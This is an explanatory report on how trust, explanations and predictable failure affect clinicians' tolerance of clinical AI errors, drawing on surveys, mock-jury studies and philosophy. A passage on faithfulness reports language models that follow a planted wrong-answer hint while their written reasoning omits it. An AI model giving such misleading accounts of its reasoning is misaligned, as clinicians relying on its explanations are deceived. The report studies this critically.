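# Trust, explainability and predictable behaviour as conditions for clinicians tolerating AI errors

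## What tolerating an AI error means and how it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Older tools apply fixed rules, like the early warning scores that add up points for an abnormal pulse or breathing rate. Newer ones use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to the records of many past patients. The resulting model is often too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey which found that about two thirds of American physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice by late 2024.

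All clinical AI systems make mistakes, and hospitals have to decide which mistakes to tolerate. Clinicians often say they could accept a system's mistakes if they understood how it works. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar view from interviews with ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The interviews concerned hypothetical tools, including an alarm that predicts cardiac arrest a few minutes ahead. None of the ten needed a perfect model, and they would accept a less accurate one as long as it was clear why it under-performed.

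Comments about hypothetical software from ten people who already knew such tools are thin evidence, but the idea has lasted. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 acute-care clinicians in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Forty-five agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs raises their trust, but only 27 agreed that AI gives reliable insights. "Accept" and "understand" each cover several different things, which need to be separated before anyone can test the claim.

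### Three senses of tolerance

A clinician can accept an error rate in advance, and researchers measure this by asking what rate would be acceptable. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues asked staff in a Copenhagen radiology department what error rate they would accept from human readers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then from AI models. The average answers were 11.3% for human readers and 6.8% for AI models.

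Tolerating an error can also mean continuing to use a system after seeing it err. This must be measured by behaviour, such as whether clinicians still open the tool and follow it. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Healthcare* describes physicians who were initially interested in a diagnostic support system. Two of them then reported errors in the medical histories that had led them to a wrong diagnosis. The reports spread, and the group permanently lost trust in the system. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms the human alternative. The term applies to these physicians only if the system was outperforming them.

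The third sense of tolerance is withholding blame, which researchers study through interviews and hypothetical cases. In the Swedish interview study *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women excused a radiologist's missed cancer far more readily than a machine's because they found human error understandable. They were speaking as patients, but their answers show that forgiveness can depend on who made the error as well as on how often errors happen.

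A team can tolerate AI errors in one of these three senses but not in another. The Copenhagen group had spent almost a year planning how to use its knee algorithm. In an external validation, the algorithm's error rate was 13%, compared with 10–14% for human readers. Although the group's members knew the algorithm would make errors, they were surprised at how sceptical they became when it misclassified the very first patient.

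Tolerating an AI tool's errors is separate from catching them. A radiologist who accepts a 7% error rate, keeps using the tool after a miss and blames nobody has tolerated its errors in every sense, but may still overlook the next one.

### Trust and reliance

Understanding an AI system is supposed to make its errors tolerable through trust. The standard account comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, process plants and similar machinery. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the person's decision follows the system's output. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

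Workload, time pressure and clinicians' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on an AI system. An emergency physician may trust a sepsis alert but have no time to open it, while an exhausted colleague follows it without trusting it much. As Lee and See put it, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between trust and reliance to language models. It describes over-reliance as a behaviour, usually unintended, that the wish to save time or effort can encourage.

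People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It is specific when it varies with the task and the moment, for example when a clinician trusts a tool for adults but doubts it for infants.

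Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). The clinicians' claim relies mainly on process. But in some of the studies Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. These findings raise the possibility that knowing where a machine fails matters more than knowing how it works. However, most of this research used simplified simulations of real plants and vehicles, long before modern AI, so it may not apply to a hospital ward.

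### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is better than oneself and not when it is worse. Following it when it is worse is over-reliance, and ignoring it when it is better is under-reliance. For numerical judgements, the usual measure of how far someone relied on the system is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − initial estimate)

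Suppose a sonographer looks at an ultrasound image of a fetal head and estimates that the pregnancy is at 200 days. The AI estimates 220 days, and the sonographer settles on 213. The weight given to the AI's advice is (213 − 200) ÷ (220 − 200) = 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65, so the final answer lies 65% of the way from the sonographer's first estimate to the AI's. A weight of 0 means the sonographer didn't move, and a weight of 1 means they fully adopted the AI's estimate. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it. The formula becomes unreliable when the two initial estimates are almost equal, because the denominator is close to zero.

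The 0.65 is also the average that *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports for ten clinicians who saw a model's estimates of gestational age without explanations. The number alone doesn't show whether relying on the machine was appropriate. Moving towards the machine was appropriate if the true age was 216 days, because the machine was then 4 days out and the sonographer 16, but the same movement was over-reliance if the true age was 204 days.

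Nicolson and colleagues classify each case by whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate and whether the clinician moved towards the model's estimate. Oddly, a change that improves the clinician's estimate can count as over-reliance under this rule. With a true age of 209 days, the sonographer's first estimate is 9 days out and the model's is 11 days out, so moving towards the model counts as over-reliance, even though the final estimate of 213 days is only 4 days out. Nicolson and colleagues use this classification to assess whether the clinician had good grounds to move, and they measure the accuracy of the result separately.

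A diagnosis offers no halfway point, so researchers record an answer before and after the advice and compare both with the truth.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreement on how to classify cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong from the outset and the final answer is wrong too. An older scheme, which ten of the studies use, counts these cases as over-reliance because the person accepted bad advice. A newer one, which another ten use, leaves them out because the advice changed nothing. Two experiments can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance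 for identical behaviour. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so even an unambiguous result would need repeating with clinicians. Raees and Papangelis insist that trust questionnaires cannot replace a measure of reliance. People may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and their score doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad.

### What the clinician sees on the screen

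The simplest display is a black-box output, which is a prediction or recommendation, such as "high risk" or "220 days", given without reasons. It may include a confidence score. The Toronto clinicians regarded such a score as a kind of explanation, but it shows only how confident the model is, not the reasons for its output.

Displays that do give grounds for an output take several forms. A heat map colours the parts of a scan that most affect the output. Nicolson and colleagues point out that it shows which areas the model relied on but not what it detected there. Their own system matches parts of the new image to parts of images from its training set and displays those similar cases. For example, it estimates a fetus's gestational age at 30 weeks because the scan resembles an earlier scan of a 30-week fetus. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*,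 Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians had judged these and related kinds of explanation.

For tabular data such as vital signs, an explanation is commonly a list of weighted patient features. Brown and colleagues showed nurses and physicians explanations of a score for the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In one example, the patient's oxygen supply about 26 hours after admission raised the predicted risk far more than the average reading did. They also showed counterfactuals, for example that this patient would drop out of the top 5% of risk with a slower pulse, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure. A third type was rules, for example that the patient will very probably stay in the top 5%, whatever else changes, if lactate, oxygen, breathing rate and pulse are above certain values. The newest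 form of explanation is a paragraph of reasoning written by a language model.

Each of these is a local explanation, which covers one output for one patient. A global explanation covers the whole system, including its design, training data and overall performance. The two support different judgements. A nurse learns little about the next patient from reading why one patient scored high, but knowing that Brown and colleagues' model was trained only on adult admissions gives the nurse a reason to doubt it on a child.

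An explanation can also be persuasive but untrue. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg, supplies the usual terms, calling an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Software trained to write convincing reasons may produce plausible explanations that aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

One way to check whether a model's stated reason affected its answer is to remove that reason and ask again. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models this way, most of them small or old, on 150 medical exam questions. In one question about a newborn, a model cited five concepts to support its answer. Deleting the small jaw and cleft palate from the question left the answer unchanged, but deleting the heart defect changed it. Across all questions, only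 23.3% of the cited concepts made a difference when removed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on three leading 2025 models and found that about 10% of the stated reasoning steps mattered.

These figures may overstate the problem. When four findings point to the same diagnosis, removing one does not change the answer, whether it comes from a doctor or a model. Bolla and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since cited concepts mattered least on easy questions, where the evidence is probably most redundant. Bolla and colleagues suspect shortcuts instead, and the removal test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

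In a second experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and two of the three almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Newer models may do better, but nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

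### Three things "understanding" might mean

The Toronto interviews mix three conditions that might make errors tolerable. The clinicians wanted reasons for a prediction, specifically which variables had driven it. They wanted failures to follow a predictable pattern, so that they would know in which situations the model might fall short. They also wanted demonstrated reliability, and said they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients.

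A system can meet any one of these conditions without the other two. Imagine three programs that look for wrist fractures on X-rays. The first marks exactly the features that led to each verdict, but it is wrong on 15% of films, with no discernible pattern. The second gives verdicts without explanations and is also wrong on 15% of films, but nearly all its errors are on films taken through a plaster cast. The third also gives no explanations, but in trials at several hospitals it was wrong on only 2% of films, scattered at random. A radiologist can check the features behind each of the first program's verdicts and disagree with them. It makes sense to ignore the second program whenever there is a cast. The third is the most accurate, but nothing in its output indicates which verdicts are wrong.

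People disagree about whether an accurate program also needs to explain its outputs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, quotes the view that clinicians need no detailed explanation of each output if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. It also quotes the opposite view, that people cannot entrust their health to a decision without knowing how it was reached. One participant in the gestational-age study agreed with the first view, writing that proven accuracy was all the explanation they needed. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, asks developers for strong performance and for warnings about where predictions are less reliable, and treats explanations as a further question. *Explainable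 artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) adds that a persuasive explanation may be poor evidence that a prediction is dependable.

The conditions can still support one another. A radiologist would soon find the second program's weakness if its explanations kept citing the edge of a plaster cast. But this works only when the errors follow a pattern. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* likewise argues that explanations help resolve disagreements between clinician and machine mostly when the error is systematic, and that random errors are much harder to identify and will probably go unnoticed when the physician happens to agree with the tool.

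## What clinicians say they will accept from AI

An error with no obvious cause made the team at Copenhagen's Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital very sceptical of its knee program, even though the likely consequences were limited. A wrong answer might lead to an unnecessary MRI scan or keyhole operation, and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer would read every film later. Until then, however, the program was sorting patients without immediate supervision, when it was intended to assist a human reader. The team now wanted to know how many such errors would be acceptable.

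### The Copenhagen poll

Lenskjold and colleagues used an anonymous polling app at a morning conference in February 2022 to ask how often radiographers and radiologists may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often AI models may. Forty-five people answered both questions. The audience included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists and radiographers, so the result reflects the views of a department more than those of a profession.

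One respondent would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded this person as an outlier, leaving 44 answers that averaged 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans. Including the outlier would raise the averages to about 8.4% and 11.7% and shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to just over 3. Answers about AI also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, more than the average itself, so 6.8% was hardly a standard that the department shared.

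Taken literally, the limit for AI would have excluded both the program and human readers, since neither had stayed within it in the validation. The limit for humans, by contrast, fell within the range that humans achieve. The questions included no figures for how well AI or humans perform.

The poll didn't ask for reasons, so Lenskjold and colleagues could only speculate about them. They suggest fear of being replaced and mistrust of a black box whose errors nobody can foresee. They also think that human colleagues have built up goodwill that a program lacks, and that a person's mistake on the first day would have caused much less alarm. Finally, they suggest that people learn from mistakes, whereas regulators usually approve medical AI in a "locked" form, which gives the same answer to the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes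 towards the use of AI in mammography* had a similar worry that a machine's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic, while a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm. Others see no good reason for a stricter limit on AI errors, and Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI*, argues that radiologists and AI should face similar expectations.

Lenskjold and colleagues recommend transparent and explainable AI, but their poll couldn't test whether it helps, because nobody answered the questions both with and without an explanation of the program. The department had trained all its employees in AI, from the secretaries to the head, yet the staff still accepted fewer errors from AI than from humans, which is some evidence against the idea that understanding AI makes people more tolerant of its errors. However, general training doesn't teach staff why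 a program misread a particular knee, and Lenskjold and colleagues expect that a department with less training might have been even stricter.

### Misses and false alarms

Clinicians weigh missed illness differently from false alarms, but an error rate combines the two. Sensitivity is the share of ill people a system flags, and specificity is the share of well people it does not flag.

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults across Sweden. It described three situations (a patient with chest pain, a patient with a sore throat, and an electrocardiogram that might show a heart attack) and stated how well humans perform in each. Respondents then wrote down the largest number of cases that an AI should be allowed to miss and, separately, the largest number it should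 be allowed to refer needlessly. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 other adults (31%) replied.

In the chest-pain case, a nurse correctly refers 84 of 100 true emergencies. Physicians required 95 from the AI and the public required all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need referral, and both groups wanted the AI to reduce that to 50. Arvidsson and colleagues report that both groups also demanded more than the human benchmark in the sore-throat and electrocardiogram cases.

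Suppose 1,000 people seek help for chest pain and 100 of them have an emergency. The nurse refers 84 of the 100, plus 594 of the other 900, which makes 678 referrals and 16 missed emergencies. An AI that just met the physicians' standard would refer 95 plus 450, so it would miss 5 emergencies while sending 133 fewer people to hospital. Adjusting a system's alarm threshold can't achieve both, because lowering it flags more people without an emergency and raising it misses more emergencies. Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that anyone can build an AI that never misses a serious disease by having it call everyone sick. Meeting the standard takes a system that is better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases.

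Heart-attack detection shows roughly how far real systems are from such demands, although the task differs from triage by a nurse. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, a meta-analysis, puts the average sensitivity of AI-read electrocardiograms at 89.4% and their specificity at 96%, with very large differences between studies. Setting a program to miss fewer heart attacks means it can rule them out in fewer patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested one such program on two groups of European patients with suspected heart attacks. At a setting that caught about 97.5% of the attacks, the program could rule one out in only 14% of one group and 19% of the other, so more than four in five patients still needed further tests. Physicians who weighed all the available information were better than the program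 at distinguishing patients who were having a heart attack from those who were not.

The Swedish respondents could ask for a better AI without giving anything up, which made it easy to set a high standard. Arvidsson and colleagues point out that an AI doesn't have to outperform people to be useful, because even modest accuracy can ease workloads and widen access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues wonder whether the same is true of their knee program, given the shortage of radiologists. Neither survey asked people how many extra errors they would accept in return for a shorter wait.

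When a study forces people to choose, they can judge humans and AI almost alike. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, patients ranked different ways of reading their retinal tests. They cared much more about the error rate and whether someone checked the result than about whether a human or an AI did the reading, and they hardly minded whether the checker was human. Yet some of them also commented that clinics shouldn't use AI at all. Clinicians may rank things differently, but the contrast between these patients' comments and their rankings is a reason to be careful about asking people for a number in isolation.

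Clinicians' standards also depend on who the tool is helping. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about one in six of those invited. For a tool that supports a dermatologist's own diagnosis, 52% wanted an error rate as low as the best dermatologist's or lower. For a tool that helps non-specialist health workers screen for melanoma, 38% did. This difference is sensible, because a specialist gains little from a tool that is no better than an average colleague, while a technician with no training in diagnosis may gain a lot from it.

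### What clinicians say would raise their trust

Darla and colleagues asked the Atlanta clinicians they surveyed how important transparency is in an AI tool, and all of them called it important or very important. In the same survey, 79% agreed that understanding AI raises their trust, while 47% agreed that its insights are reliable. Darla and colleagues take this difference as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but it might equally arise because the first statement is about what would help in general and the second is about today's AI. A clinician can agree with the first and reject the second without seeing any connection between them. The survey also didn't compare clinicians who understood a tool with clinicians who didn't.

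In the same survey, 75% of clinicians said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill patient or an emergency patient without a diagnosis. This result is harder to fit with the idea that trust follows understanding, because the clinicians understood AI equally well in every scenario, while the harm an error could do differed.

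Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid for a patient with an infection. Seven preferred an alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the study behind it, and two others wanted a short alert with the same link. Such a link is what this report calls evidence of reliability, because it shows that the recommendation has helped patients before, not how the software arrived at it for this one. The alerts also differed in several other ways, and some of the researchers were on the team running the trial that the alerts came from, so these preferences are only weak evidence. But one of the 11, an emergency physician, also based trust on evidence, describing a rule of "trust, but verify" and no trust for a system without robust data behind it.

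Partridge and colleagues asked Australian dermatologists what they would need to know in order to trust AI. Accuracy and other measures of performance ranked highest, with 91% rating them essential or highly important, followed by the tool's limitations (90%), the data and populations behind it (82%), its intended purpose (81%) and its benefits (78%). These are all facts about the whole system that a manufacturer could print on a label, rather than explanations of individual diagnoses. When asked about risks, however, 57% were also largely or very largely concerned about not understanding how the AI reached its result, slightly fewer than the 59% who were as concerned about inaccurate diagnoses.

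Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units around Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The clinicians wanted explanations for complicated patients and unfamiliar situations, such as a suspected pneumonia that could easily be another lung disease. They saw less need for them in routine decisions, such as allocating beds, ordering standard blood tests or giving pain relief. Some expected junior staff to benefit most, because they are still learning to reason about patients. Senior clinicians would look at an explanation mainly when the output surprised them. Seven of the 14 asked for explanations to be short and optional.

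Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and that clinicians later judge it by its record. Eleven of the 14 clinicians said that repeated use, consistent performance and seeing how patients fared would shape their trust. One doctor said they would trust a system more quickly if it had always outperformed the clinicians at a similar hospital.

In part of each interview, Rahman and colleagues tested these opinions using a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed the clinicians the same warning with two explanations, produced by different methods, that each named the three factors that had supposedly contributed most. For one patient, the first method named the vital sign that later set off the alarm as the main factor, while the second didn't name it. This didn't trouble the clinicians much. Six of the 14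 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse said that a nurse would still examine the patient after a warning with a poor explanation.

The participants seem to put reliability ahead of explanations, but the warnings in both test cases were correct. Rahman and colleagues chose correct warnings to find out whether a bad explanation would put clinicians off a good prediction. The interviews therefore can't show whether a good explanation would make clinicians more willing to accept a bad prediction, which is the claim about understanding and tolerance. The participants did predict that too many false alarms would erode their trust and lead them to ignore the tool.

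None of the 14 clinicians was speaking from experience with AI, because 11 had used only simpler decision support and three worked with paper charts.

Clinicians may also judge an AI's reliability by whether it agrees with them. Twelve of the 14 Australians said that alignment with their own view of the patient fosters trust. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which pools the findings of many interview studies, reports that many people considered a system credible if its results matched clinicians' opinions. This test fails in the cases where an AI could be most useful. If the AI finds a cancer that the clinician has missed, the disagreement counts against the AI, at least until a biopsy confirms the cancer. A clinician who judges this way will also tolerate errors they share with the AI, because they will mistake the agreement for a sign that both are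 right.

### Blame

Even clinicians who fully understand a tool have to consider how others will judge them if a patient is harmed. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system, and 41% favoured splitting responsibility between the radiologist and the manufacturer.

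Lawsuits over medical AI are still too few and too slow to study, and most malpractice cases end in private settlements. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues have therefore tested invented cases on mock jurors. Their first experiment, *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists* (2025), involved a radiologist who misses a brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises the results. An AI having found the bleed weakened the radiologist's defence. If the AI had missed it too, half the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third among participants who were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong.

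In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), the same group varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleed on a scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal, and a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

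The missed bleed and the injury were identical in both versions. The second reading made no medical difference, but it did show that the radiologist had taken care. Nobody knows yet whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed (AJMC, 2026). Even with the second reading, more than half the participants blamed the radiologist.

Such verdicts give radiologists a reason to go along with AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then face anxiety and extra tests.

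A simple calculation shows why understanding might not help. Let *p* be the chance, in the radiologist's own opinion after reading the scan, that the AI's alarm is right. Let *L* be what it would cost the radiologist personally to overrule a correct alarm, and *C* what it costs the radiologist to order another test. A radiologist who thinks only of these personal costs will order the test whenever

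*p* × *L* > *C*, or in other words *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

In a hypothetical case where wrongly dismissing an AI alarm would be 500 times as bad for a radiologist as ordering a test, the radiologist orders one whenever the alarm has more than a 0.2% chance of being right. If an explanation then shows that the AI was probably reacting to a harmless streak in the image, the radiologist's estimate might drop from 5% to 1%. The radiologist now has good reason to dismiss the alarm, but 1% is still above 0.2%, so the test goes ahead. Every false alarm leads to a test in this way, which gives the radiologist grounds to resent a high rate of false alarms however well the software explains them. An explanation that made the mistake quite obvious could still bring *p*, the chance that the alarm is right, below 0.2%. Lowering *L*, the penalty for wrongly dismissing an alarm, would work too, and both experiments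 suggest ways to do so, by telling the court how often the AI is wrong and by having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

Legal scholars once feared that malpractice law would deter doctors from taking an AI's unusual advice, because the law tends to protect doctors who follow standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts leave the verdict to lay jurors. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected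 the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

The most revealing comparison is between two doctors who both gave the non-standard dose, one on the AI's advice and one against it.

| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
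| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

German physicians rated the doctor who gave the non-standard dose on the AI's advice 0.76 points higher than the doctor who gave it against the advice. The difference was 0.42 points for American adults and too small to distinguish from chance for German adults. Agreeing with the AI did not lower the rating in any group. All the averages were above the middle of the scale, so participants found even the lowest-rated decision fairly reasonable. Still, the direction of the effect matches the mock-jury experiments. Once a hospital has installed an AI, doctors who fear blame have more reason to follow it than to avoid it, and this could lead them to over-rely on it without really trusting it.

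Hospitals also face blame. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how people, most of them British, said they would react after medical harm. In a first study of about 300 people, participants held the hospital least responsible when a physician had acted alone, more responsible when a physician and an AI had worked together, and most responsible when the AI had acted alone. A second study, of about 600 people, compared three kinds of collaboration. The averages below come from the paper's supplement, and higher numbers mean a harsher reaction.

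| Who was involved | Hospital responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Physician and AI, "autonomous" | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Physician and AI, "sequential" | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Physician and AI, "interactive" | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration brought the public's reaction down to about the level for a physician alone. Under the other two arrangements, involving a physician did not measurably improve the reaction to the hospital compared with AI alone. The wish to sue was lower with interactive collaboration than with AI alone (4.09 against 4.62), but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Like the second reading of the brain scan, interactive collaboration seems to soften the public's reaction because a person was visibly engaged in the decision,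 which is different from the clinician understanding the software. A hospital that expects complaints of this kind may not tolerate errors that its own doctors would have accepted.

### From stated standards to behaviour

All these respondents were answering questions about hypothetical patients. Their answers are a fair guide to what they would object to. A Swedish hospital that bought a triage system with 88% sensitivity could expect resistance from its physicians, even though the system would outperform the nurse. Developers can also learn from the answers which information clinicians will ask for first. The answers are a poorer guide to what clinicians will do with a tool once they have it.

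In the Australian survey, dermatologists' use of AI did not match the standard they set for it. Just over half said that AI must at least match the best dermatologist before it can support a diagnosis. Only 8% rated the accuracy of the available tools as good, and nobody rated it excellent. Yet 43% had used AI for clinical purposes, most of them rarely. Partridge and colleagues suggest that some may have been curious. A dermatologist can also try a tool without acting on its output.

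Arvidsson and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of British general practitioners using generative AI that isn't certified for medical use rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, without proper validation or any agreed standard of performance. In Sweden, just over 70% of physicians had tried chat-based tools, though few used them for clinical decisions. Those physicians trusted the chat tools about as much as they trusted the AI that now routinely interprets electrocardiograms.

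Most clinicians who answer these surveys have not used AI in practice, so they are predicting how they would react to its errors. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* surveyed 498 physicians, three fifths of them in radiology, and found that 32% used AI for medical purposes. In the Atlanta survey, 39% had ever used it in practice. Experience could make those who haven't used it more tolerant if the errors turn out to be rare and easy to spot, or less tolerant if they are bizarre.

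The Copenhagen team may have misjudged its own reaction partly because people state their limits as percentages but encounter errors one at a time. Its program was wrong on 13% of knees in validation. At that rate, it would have about an even chance of misclassifying at least one of its first five patients. Even at the 6.8% limit the staff later named, it would have about an even chance of making an error within the first ten.

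## Philosophical arguments about errors no one can explain

The Copenhagen team knew roughly how often its knee program was wrong but saw no obvious reason for the error on the first patient. Surveys can measure how much such an error bothers people. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether it should, which surveys can't settle. Some think a good record is reason enough to accept a result nobody can explain. Others think unexplained errors are worse than ordinary ones, or that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust or forgive.

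### Reliability without understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a physician can have good reason to believe a result that nobody can explain. They call this view computational reliabilism.

1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. Evidence from outside an algorithm can show that the algorithm is such a process.
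3. So physicians can be justified in believing a black box's results without knowing how it reached them.

Their example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. A run of good results isn't enough, because an unreliable program can be lucky for a while. What sets a reliable process apart is that

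P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results right by luck)

The second premise is therefore the harder one to establish, because it requires telling reliability from luck. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence, taken from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the program's output with known solutions and real data, vary the model to see whether a result depends on one poor simplification, look at how earlier systems have fared, and ask experts to judge the output. Durán and Jongsma put most weight on experts, partly because reliability varies between hospitals. The cancer adviser Watson for Oncology, for example, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

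Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, add open scientific debate to the list. Software from the company BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Without needing to examine how the software worked, other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the BenevolentAI team then advised caution for those patients.

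Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace this kind of evidence. Suppose a second program explains a skin-cancer classifier by relating the size, shape and colour of a mole to the diagnosis. The physician may find the explanation appealing but still needs a reason to believe it, because the second program may be biased or leave something out. If a third program explained the second, the physician would need a reason to believe that one too.

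This regress doesn't arise for tools simple enough to read directly, such as an early warning score. For more complex tools, a reliabilist can test the explanations the same way as the diagnoses. If the explanations usually pass a removal test like the one Bolla and colleagues used, the physician has some evidence that they are faithful and doesn't need a third program. The regress is therefore a reason to test explanations before relying on them, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

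The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that reliability can lapse. They imagine an algorithm that has learned to suspect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps overestimating how serious these patients' cancers are, and some have surgery they don't need. Nobody notices, because a patient who has had an unnecessary operation looks like one whom surgery has cured. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the problem. A reliabilist can answer that hospitals should keep testing, but the example also shows how an explanation could improve reliability. A doctor who saw that the diagnosis depended on the patient's postcode, and who knew the factory had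 closed, could object at once.

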